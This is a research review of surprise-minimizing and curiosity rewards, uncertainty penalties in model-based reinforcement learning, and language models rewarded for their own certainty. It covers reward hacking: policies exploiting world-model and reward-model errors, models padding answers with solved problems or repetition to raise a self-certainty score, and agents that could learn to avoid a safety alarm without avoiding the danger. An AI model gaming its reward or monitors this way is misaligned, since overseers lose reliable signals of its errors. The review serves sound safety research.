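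On a small field, however, the agent chose to avoid the butterflies. A random agent already caught most of them there, so avoiding them changed the entropy about as much as catching them did. The method identifies whether the agent can more easily raise or lower its surprise, which may not be the useful direction.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, tried to replace the switch with one objective, called PRIME:

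score = expected information gain − λ × irreducible surprise

Irreducible surprise is the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. With λ at 0.5, the random red-or-green light scores −0.35 because all of its 0.69 nats of surprise are irreducible. A closed door that hides one of two equally likely but fixed rooms scores 0.69 until the agent looks, and zero afterwards. The agent therefore explores while there is something to learn and then avoids noise.

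The researchers could not compute this score directly, so they approximated it, mainly by counting visits. They trained each agent 15 times on small versions of the maze and the butterfly field.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
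| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

SMiRL again failed in the maze. It caught only slightly more butterflies than the random agent, although it trained for far less time than in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments. The agent that sought disagreement between models did worse than random on the butterfly field. RND, a curiosity method that rewards errors in reproducing the output of a fixed random network, did well in both environments. Furutanpey and Dustdar say this is to be expected where noise is about equally strong everywhere. Random lights had distracted RND in Fickinger and colleagues' buildings, but these results show that the noisy-TV problem does not affect every curious agent in every noisy environment.

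Curiosity can get an agent out of a dark room, but the agent needs another goal to stay out. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate at reaching the maze exit had fallen to 0.04, and the success rate of every other agent without a task reward had declined too. Once the agents had learned all they could from the maze, they had no other reason to reach the exit.

### Predictability as part of a larger goal

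Developers are more likely to add a small reward for predictability to an agent's task than to make predictability its only goal. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) added such a reward for a simulated agent that set hourly energy prices for office workers to reduce their building's electricity bill.

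reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward

With α at 0.12, the agent reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without the surprise reward. The useful range of α was narrow in this simulation. A value of 0.01 made no noticeable difference, and values of 0.25 or more led to a worse final result than no surprise reward.

The agent lowered its surprise by changing the workers' habits. The workers used energy more consistently, as the researchers had hoped, but also concentrated their use just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues note that such peaks would be bad for the grid on a large scale. So predictable energy use did not ensure a good pattern. The researchers attribute the peaks to costs missing from the simulation, not to the surprise reward.

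Selection can take the place of reward. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes an evolutionary method that selects robot controllers for low surprise, using a score summed over the whole swarm. The method was tested in simulation and on real robots. Keeping the warehouse robot with the fewest alarms is a similar kind of selection, except that the swarm researchers intended to select for low surprise.

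### Do language models make their surroundings more predictable?

A language model learns to predict text, and an assistant built on one also acts through the text it writes. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that such models already resemble the agents of active inference, which reduce prediction error by changing either their predictions or the world. What language models mostly lacked in 2023, they say, was a fast loop from their actions back to their training. They describe three ways to close it:

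- A model's outputs appear on the internet and become training data for its successor.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on users' conversations with the model.
- The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' replies.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. The paper includes no experiment to test this.

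By 2026, some people defended a stronger version, in which language models have no goals apart from prediction and each output continues whatever situation the model finds most coherent. They point to models that recognize a test as artificial and misbehave anyway, as though misbehavior naturally came next in the story. But a model that had learned to treat artificial scenarios as harmless games might do the same, so the behavior doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

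The usual training objective gives little direct support to either version. In the first stage of training, the model predicts fixed text that it cannot influence, so it can reduce its error only by improving its predictions. Later training rewards good answers or has the model imitate them, but an answer can be good without making the world more predictable.

Asvin G. and Lindsey provide the best evidence that models respond to their own predictability. They found that assistants are more certain when reading their own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the effect first appeared after training on example answers, and only in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between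 answers extended it to other text.

Neither of these two stages requires the model to generate text and then learn from the consequences. An aim of controlling future inputs is therefore not needed to explain the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that later training may simply make the model more confident as an assistant, and that unsurprising text then makes it more confident still. They measured how one additional token changed the model's entropy:

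relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprise − entropy) / entropy + β

Here *a* measures how strongly the model reacts when a token is more surprising than predicted. Its value was similar with and without the assistant format. But β was near zero without the format and strongly negative with it, so in the assistant format the model's predictions became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as predicted.

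Some of this feedback occurs without assistant training. The researchers made the base version of Llama, which was trained only to predict text, favor its most probable tokens. Its entropy fell as it wrote, because each predictable token made the next prediction more confident. The sampling method caused this drop, not any preference for predictable text.

These results show that models become predictable to themselves, but not that they try to make their surroundings predictable. A better test would give an agent two equally good ways to do a task, one with familiar consequences and one with unfamiliar consequences, and check whether it preferred the familiar one when neither its instructions nor its rewards favored it.

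Developers can also deliberately train a model to match its own predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a language model's behavior agree with its descriptions of that behavior. If a model flatters users but describes itself as never doing so, training can remove the mismatch by stopping the flattery or by changing the description. The standard method adjusts both, while one-sided versions hold either the behavior or the description fixed. A monitor that checked only for agreement would not flag a model that flattered users and accurately described itself as doing so.

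### Agents that alarms only halt or fine

In the reinforcement learning experiments above, low surprise earned reward or improved a candidate's chance of selection. The PRIME agent was rewarded for learning and penalized for noise. Unlike the warehouse robot, none of these agents had a separate task that a surprise alarm could interrupt.

A limited search found no published study in which an agent learned to avoid a surprise alarm that only halted or penalized it. Most related work is on building detectors. Domberg and Schildbach, for example, began monitoring only after training, so their policies could not learn the consequences of an alarm. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), the randomness of the policy's choices was only weakly related to the world model's surprise throughout training. This gives no sign that ordinary task training makes a policy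 sensitive to the signal a monitor would use.

The SMiRL results do not settle what a halted agent would learn, because a halt affects agents rewarded for a task differently from agents rewarded for low surprise. A delivery robot loses reward when it is halted, and it can gain by avoiding halts under the conditions worked out in the previous section. An agent rewarded for low surprise might instead gain from a halt, since a robot that stands still keeps seeing the same scene. It could even learn to set off the alarm, much as the VizDoom agents learned to die.

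To test this directly, researchers could train two groups of robots on the same deliveries, with the same alarm. In one group the alarm would halt the robot, and in the other it would only record the event. Both groups would have a safe detour and an easy way to block the sensor, and the researchers would count dangerous crossings with equipment the robots could not affect. If the robots in the first group had fewer alarms than those in the second but just as many dangerous crossings, they would have learned to avoid the alarm without avoiding the danger.

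## Does model uncertainty still reveal errors after a policy has exploited the model?

Some reinforcement learning methods subtract the uncertainty of an agent's predictive model from its task reward, so the agent earns more reward when this warning signal is low. They use uncertainty rather than surprise because the agent practices on imagined events and has no real observations to compare with its predictions. The penalty is meant to keep the agent away from places where the model is wrong, but it also puts optimization pressure on the signal, since the agent gains from any error the signal misses.

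### How a policy exploits its model

A policy trained in a learned model shifts toward the actions with the highest predicted reward. A prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its reward, and training reinforces the action in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong when a policy optimizes against it. Researchers call this model exploitation.

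Suppose the warehouse robot can choose among ten routes that are all worth 10, and its model estimates each value with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 13.1 on average. With 1,000 routes it will be about 16.5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more routes finds larger overestimates.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe the problem with a bound:

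true return ≥ predicted return − C

The return is the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. C is an upper bound on how much the model can overestimate a policy's return. C grows with the length of the imagined sequences, called rollouts, and with the model's largest error in the region where the policy uses it. Shorter rollouts reduce C but can make the policy shortsighted. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can retain the model's biases even if it stops using the model after training.

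Exploitation is especially hard to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. If the model is wrong about an action missing from that data, the agent cannot try the action and collect new data to correct the error.

### Penalizing uncertainty

The standard defence dates from 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies inside a learned model with

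penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u is the model's uncertainty about the outcome of an action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalized return in the model cannot exceed its true return under two conditions: u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough to cover the reward that such an error could cost. It follows that

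true return of the trained policy ≥ true return of any other policy − 2λ × total u for that other policy

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate the other policy by up to λ times that policy's total u, and the penalty subtracts another λ times that total. The policy that made the recordings should have a low total u, because the model learned from those recordings. The trained policy should therefore do at least nearly as well as that policy.

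In practice, nobody knows the true error. MOPO trains an ensemble in which each member predicts a Gaussian, and takes the largest predicted width as u. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, instead uses the largest difference between any two members' best guesses:

end the rollout with a fixed penalty if max |μᵢ − μⱼ| > threshold

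A MOPO agent can pass through an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough, but a MOReL agent cannot.

Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver through an aisle, a route worth 10, or take a shortcut across a wet floor, which is worth 2 because the robot usually skids. Five ensemble members predict the value of each route. Here, u is the standard deviation of their predictions and λ is 1.

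| Ensemble | Route | Predictions | Average | u | Penalized value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members make different errors | Aisle | 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.16 | 9.84 | 10 |
| Members make different errors | Short cut | 8, 10, 13, 16, 18 | 13 | 4.12 | 8.88 | 2 |
| Members share an error | Aisle | 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.16 | 9.84 | 10 |
| Members share an error | Short cut | 12.8, 12.9, 13, 13.1, 13.2 | 13 | 0.16 | 12.84 | 2 |

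When the members make different errors, the penalty makes the robot choose the aisle. A MOReL threshold of 2 would also rule out the short cut, where the members' predictions differ by as much as 10. The conditions of the proof are still not met, because the average prediction for the short cut is too high by 11 and the penalty is only 4.12. The penalty is large enough to change the robot's choice only because the short cut's apparent advantage was 3.

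When the members share an error, perhaps because all their recordings came from dry floors, the robot takes the short cut. Both routes have the same penalty, so no value of λ would change its choice. Each prediction can be split into three parts:

prediction = true value + shared error + member's own error

The standard deviation measures distances from the ensemble's average. That average contains the shared error too, so the shared error cancels out.

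### Replaying exploitative policies in the true simulator

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether uncertainty still tracks error when a policy exploits the model. They used HalfCheetah and Hopper, two of the simulated robots from Hong's drift experiments.

1. They trained ensembles on recorded data, then trained policies inside these models for 500 iterations without an uncertainty penalty.
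2. They compared each policy's predicted return with its return in the true simulator, and selected the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They ran these policies inside the model and recorded its uncertainty at every step.
4. They loaded each imagined state and action into the true simulator to find out what would really have happened next.
5. They calculated the correlation between the model's uncertainty and its squared error.

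For comparison, the ensembles were also tested on recordings of other policies acting in the same environments. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, which is 1 when both rank all the steps in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploitative policies |
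|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted width (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the members' disagreement with the noise they predict. Its correlation with error fell noticeably on HalfCheetah but did not change on Hopper. Part of the drop could be statistical, because a correlation tends to fall when the errors cover a narrower range. Still, Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers need penalties that better detect the errors arising in this kind of training.

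The test shows what happens when a policy exploits the model, but not when it exploits the monitor. The policies were trained without a penalty for uncertainty, so training did not favor errors with low ensemble uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 action sequences look better in the model than they are, and uncertainty is high for 990 of them. A policy trained without the penalty will probably settle on one of the 990, and a test of that policy will make uncertainty look reliable. The penalty lowers the scores of those 990, so a policy trained with it is more likely to settle on one of the other ten. To find out how often this happens, researchers could repeat the replay with policies trained at several values of λ and count the large errors that had low uncertainty.

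Lu and colleagues also found that uncertainty can be low far from the training data. The ensemble standard deviation identified the largest 10% of prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for identifying the 10% of steps furthest from the data was only 0.79. One possible cause is that a network can form similar internal representations of very different inputs. Low uncertainty far from the data is dangerous when the prediction is wrong, but a model can also predict correctly on inputs unlike its training data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why training inside a model works.

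### Training against the penalty

Yu and colleagues trained policies with a penalty based on the model's estimated uncertainty, and compared their true returns with those of policies trained without it. In one case they instead based the penalty on the model's true error, taken from the simulator. The running task used recordings of HalfCheetah running. In the jumping task, the robot had to jump while it ran. In the angle task, an Ant robot had to run at 30 degrees, but the recordings showed it running straight ahead.

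| Penalty | HalfCheetah running | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted width | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | Not available |

On the jumping task, policies penalized for estimated uncertainty did about as well as policies penalized for the true model error. If they had mainly learned to exploit errors where estimated uncertainty was low, their true returns should have been much lower. This is fairly good evidence that a policy does not always learn to game the penalty.

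However, the pressure was weaker than it could have been in the jumping and angle tasks, because Yu and colleagues generated the imagined rollouts with random actions. This worked better than using the policy's own actions. The policy still learned which of the random actions had high penalized rewards, but it could not steer the rollouts towards the model's blind spots. When the Ant had to run at 60 degrees, the average return fell to 841, about the average in the recordings. This could mean that the policy was too cautious or that the penalty missed errors.

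A high return also doesn't clearly show that the penalty catches errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which eliminated model errors and made the uncertainty penalty zero everywhere. The methods failed in most environments, even though performance should have improved.

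The cause was the short rollouts. These algorithms learn the value of each state partly from the value of the next one:

value now ← reward + discount × value of the next state

Suppose every rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps. If the robot needs all five steps to reach a certain corner, the corner appears only at the end of a rollout. The algorithm uses the corner's value to update the position before it, but never updates the corner's own value. If that value starts too high, the robot learns to head for the corner, and the overestimate spreads to other positions. Sims and colleagues found that the sampled rewards stayed below 10, but the estimated values would have required rewards of about 100 million. Exaggerated rewards from the model therefore did not cause the values to explode.

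Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties worked mostly by making these end states less attractive. If so, detecting model errors may have contributed less to MOPO's gains on the jumping and angle tasks than it seems.

Researchers have tested a similar defence in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. The language model can exploit the reward model's errors, just as a robot's policy can exploit errors in its world model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes using several reward models cautiously, either by subtracting a penalty for their disagreement or by using only the lowest score. Using the lowest score protects against overestimates as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. In the warehouse example,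 the lowest score for the short cut would be 8 when the models make different errors and 12.8 when they share one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also includes the disagreement penalty in training, and notes that ordinary ensembles may lack diversity.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. Some exploits survived because all the reward models made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the remaining exploits. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, but the trained policy converges on whatever the members' shared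 bias favors. Reward models predict people's preferences instead of physical events, but the result matches what the warehouse example would suggest.

### Errors that every member shares

Predictors can share errors before any policy exploits them. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three predictors shared a frozen, pretrained image encoder and learned to predict its encoding of the next image. A scripted pusher with no reward to maximize then moved the block in 200 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair were identical until the researchers changed one thing.

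When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% when nothing had changed. A change in lighting, which left the physics the same, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level. Prediction error, the alarm signal from the earlier monitoring studies, rose to 2.08 times its usual level on the slippery floor.

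The predictors missed the change because they did not use information about the block's motion. Each received three successive images, which contained enough information to tell whether the block was sliding. Khan and Šiljak removed the motion by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest one. On the slippery floor, this changed the predictors' errors by less than 3%. The original developers' fully trained predictor also did no worse without the motion.

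In training, the floor's friction never varied and the block moved only when pushed, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image, and the predictors did not have to learn about sliding. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, and propose predictors that infer properties such as friction from recent motion. Their evidence comes from one task and an ensemble of three lightly trained predictors, so other models may behave differently.

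Disagreement also became less useful over longer rollouts. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead under familiar conditions, and 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. MOPO and similar methods apply their penalties to imagined rollouts, so they may rely on disagreement where it is least informative.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in models of the type used by Dreamer, the family of algorithms behind several of the self-monitors described earlier. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, then started 50-step imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. From unfamiliar states, disagreement among five predictors was high at first but quickly fell to its usual level, while the imagined body positions moved further from those the same actions produced in the true simulator.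 The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting back to familiar states, whether or not the real robot would return to them. The agent also appears to perform well in many of those states, which would explain the overestimated rewards. A policy trained in such a model with a disagreement penalty could collect high predicted rewards and incur little penalty without having to search for errors that the penalty misses. Berger and colleagues did not train policies with the penalty, and they describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. Khan and Šiljak did not see the same drift in their model, where disagreement kept rising over 50 steps even as it became a poorer guide to error.

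### Deciding where to trust the model

Some newer methods use uncertainty to choose which imagined events a policy may learn from. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, keep a running average of disagreement for each step of a rollout. They flag a step when

disagreement > average + β × standard deviation

and discard the whole rollout if too many of its steps are flagged. This tolerates a brief rise in uncertainty while the agent explores. In a driving simulator, their agent covered 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, although the two were similar per metre driven.

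Liu and colleagues also reward the agent for disagreement, so that it explores places where the model needs more data. This reward increases disagreement, while the filter removes the most uncertain rollouts, but neither helps detect errors on which the predictions agree. Their method builds on DreamerV3, so if disagreement falls during long rollouts, as Berger and colleagues observed, the filter could keep rollouts whose predictions are badly wrong.

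*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes an agent that switches between a plan made with its world model and a policy trained to be cautious. The agent follows the plan only if its estimated value is at least as high as the policy's and its estimated safety cost is no higher. Otherwise, it falls back on the policy. But both estimates come from networks trained as part of the world model, so an error that makes a dangerous plan look safe could also lead the agent to choose it.

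Frauenknecht and colleagues use two limits to decide when a rollout should end:

end the rollout if u at this step ≥ κ₁, or if total u so far > κ₂

The first limit stops the rollout when it enters an uncertain region, and the second stops it when many small uncertainties have built up. With κ₁ at 1 and κ₂ at 3, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.4 at every step would end at the eighth step. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the model can represent the real environment and that the ensemble has no systematic bias within the trusted region. The second assumption rules out the shared errors that made the penalty fail in the warehouse example.

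One system trains a safety filter to avoid both failures and regions where its model is uncertain. This training optimizes directly against the uncertainty estimate, yet the system had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures. Unlike MOPO, it keeps collecting real data and retraining its model. The same approach taught a small one-wheeled robot to race after 11 minutes of real driving, with each new policy providing data for the next model.

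Collecting data with the current policy can correct errors shared across the ensemble because the policy takes the robot where the model's predictions are too high. In the warehouse example, the robot would try the short cut and receive about 2 instead of the predicted 13, and every member of the ensemble could then train on the example they had all lacked. There the robot would only skid on a wet floor, but beside a loading pit it might be destroyed before it could provide the data.

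## What happens when language models are rewarded for their own certainty?

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models with rewards calculated only from the models' own next-token probabilities, without checking whether the answers were right. These experiments are the closest large-scale test of what happens when a signal from an agent's own predictions becomes its reward. The signal is the whole reward, and one network produces both the behavior and the score. The robot experiments instead combined an uncertainty penalty with a task reward and used separate networks for the policy and the predictive model.

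Researchers rewarded models for their own certainty to make training cheaper. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually needs a correct answer to every problem, and for programming it needs tests that a program must pass. Models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so confidence might be a free substitute for a correct answer. A monitor that uses a model's uncertainty relies on much the same assumption.

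### Measuring self-certainty

Self-certainty measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the self-certainty of one prediction is

self-certainty = KL(uniform ‖ prediction) = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens. Real vocabularies are far larger, but four tokens are enough to show how the formula behaves.

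| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | 0.02 |

The formula has no term for the correct token. In the third row, surprise is 0.03 nats if the favored token is correct and 4.61 nats if one of the others is, but self-certainty is 2.08 either way. In this respect, self-certainty is closer to model uncertainty than to surprise, because it never compares the prediction with anything outside the model.

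Self-certainty also has no upper limit. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so most of the score depends on how improbable the rejected tokens are, and a model can keep raising it long after settling on a choice. Between the last two rows, entropy falls by only 0.14 nats while self-certainty rises by 1.72.

Researchers have also tried other certainty rewards. One is the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote. This is the negative of the average surprise over those tokens, so it is the closest equivalent to SMiRL's reward for low surprise.

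### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor that uses self-certainty as the only reward. It works as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to the same problem.
2. The algorithm calculates the average self-certainty of each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
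4. Training makes the answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose there were only three answers, scoring 20, 22 and 24. Step 3 would turn these scores into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. It would turn scores of 23.98, 24 and 24.02 into the same three numbers. Tiny differences between scores can therefore matter as much as large ones, so the pressure towards certainty does not fade when all the answers are already confident.

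Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 math problems. They compared Intuitor with the same algorithm rewarding correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition math) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
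| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to the supervised method on math and did better on code, although neither method had trained on code. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model at first answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of GSM8K. After training with Intuitor, it solved 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from its own confidence, so some of the gains from this kind of training probably come from learning to answer in the right form.

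### Frozen and co-evolving scorers

In Intuitor, the model being trained scores its own answers, so the scorer changes with the policy, as a co-evolving monitor would. Zhao and colleagues also tested a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. By about the 100th update, the policy trained with the frozen scorer had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. With the co-evolving scorer, training stayed stable for the length of the experiment.

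The extra problem probably raised the score because its solution was easy to predict. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average self-certainty of 15, adding 200 tokens with an average of 25 raises the overall average to 20 without improving the original answer.

This result challenges the expectation that a frozen monitor is safer. Freezing the scorer prevents the kind of loosening that occurred when the warehouse robot's model widened its predictions during training. But it also gives the policy a fixed target, and the policy can search for text that the scorer overrates, much as policies exploit a fixed world model. A co-evolving scorer is a moving target, but each update to the policy also changes the scorer.

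How self-certainty is used in training also matters. Intuitor scores finished answers by self-certainty and makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the network's parameters to increase self-certainty directly, performance collapsed, even though the scorer was changing along with the network.

### What happened in longer runs

The main Intuitor runs made only about one pass through the math problems. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the same settings but trained for 300 updates, or about six passes. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass and later fell. The model learned to add new, unrelated questions to its answers, much as the policy had done with the frozen scorer. So the co-evolving scorer seems to have delayed this exploit without preventing it.

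Ghimire and colleagues also found almost no correlation between average reward and accuracy during training. A developer without correct answers to check against would have had little warning that accuracy was falling, since the reward did not fall with it.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger divergence between certainty and accuracy. Between updates 30 and 80 of training with Intuitor, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family, also fell to zero.

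One of their examples shows how a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In a problem involving the divisors of 284, the model calculated that 284/2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It rechecked the list repeatedly without correcting the omission, which mainly added predictable text. From the best version of the model to the last, the self-certainty of its answer rose from 93.74 to 101.60.

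### How sharpening can help and then hurt

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's initial preferences, making likely answers more likely whether or not they are correct.

Their main proof concerns a related reward, majority voting. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer that agrees with the most common one earns 1. If training fully optimized this reward in each round, then

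new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Real updates go only part of the way. The table shows what happens if the odds double each round, starting with a majority answer that has a probability of 40% and a rival that has 35%.

| Round | Majority answer | Rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
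| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

The model's accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 96% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 35% to 3% if the rival answer is right. The majority-vote reward rises by the same amount in both cases. He et al. extend the argument to self-certainty and other rewards by writing them all in the same mathematical form.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five different rewards. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favored short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting were among the slowest to degrade, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the problems. Even with the most stable settings the researchers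 found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

Tests on single problems support the sharpening argument. The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for assigning high probability to its own text. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

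However, sharpening explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. Suppose the model's most common answer is initially right on 60 problems out of 100. If sharpening makes the model certain of its most common answer on every problem, its accuracy will be 60%. That is probably higher than at the start, because the model no longer gives occasional wrong answers to those 60 problems. Accuracy should then stay at 60%. It can fall to zero only if the most common answers change, and the proof assumes they don't.

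In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models using their own majority-vote answers. The accuracy of those answers declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when they used the true answers to remove every problem with a wrong majority, which is good evidence that wrong answers cause the collapse by reinforcing themselves. Providing true labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems also helped.

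### Collapse on programming problems

Two of Intuitor's developers also contributed to a study of code reasoning that had less encouraging results. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and compared four certainty rewards with a reward for passing tests.

| Measurement | Near the start | Certainty rewards, update 100 | Reward for passing tests, update 100 |
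|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | About 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | About 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Share of repeated text | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The model rewarded for self-certainty solved only 9.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems by update 200, while the model rewarded for passing tests had reached 15.4% by update 100. A model rewarded for low entropy reached 16.6% at update 30, but it did not keep that advantage.

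Answers got longer in the Intuitor exploit but much shorter here. Some shortening may have helped at first, because answers were limited to 8,192 tokens and a program that is cut off cannot pass. Later, the shortening removed most of the reasoning the model needed. A developer who watched only for unusually long answers would have caught the exploit in math but missed this one.

The damage also became harder to undo as self-certainty training continued. When Jin and colleagues took the model from update 50 and rewarded it for passing tests for another 40 updates, it reached 15.1%, almost the same as a model trained with the test reward throughout. When they started from update 105, it reached only 12.0%, because the model's answers had become so similar that there was little variation to learn from.

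The most important question for a monitor is whether certainty still separates right answers from wrong ones after training has rewarded it. Zhao and colleagues found that certainty separated them better after Intuitor training than after training on correct answers. Jin and colleagues found the opposite on code, where their model became more confident about both right and wrong programs and the gap in confidence between them shrank. Ghimire and colleagues likewise found that Intuitor raised confidence on math problems whether or not the answer was correct. The length of training may explain some of the disagreement, because Jin and colleagues tested their model at update 105, when its answers had already become very short. If so, certainty can become a better signal at first and then lose its value as training with the same reward continues.

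### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. call collapse inevitable once the model's confidence no longer matches correctness. They regard this as a basic limit of such rewards, not an engineering problem. But their experiments include two exceptions.

Training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse, even though every run had 600 updates. In an extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other math tests improved. The researchers suggest that a small set of problems changes the model only locally, and found that training on 512 problems moved it about twice as far from the original as training on 32 did.

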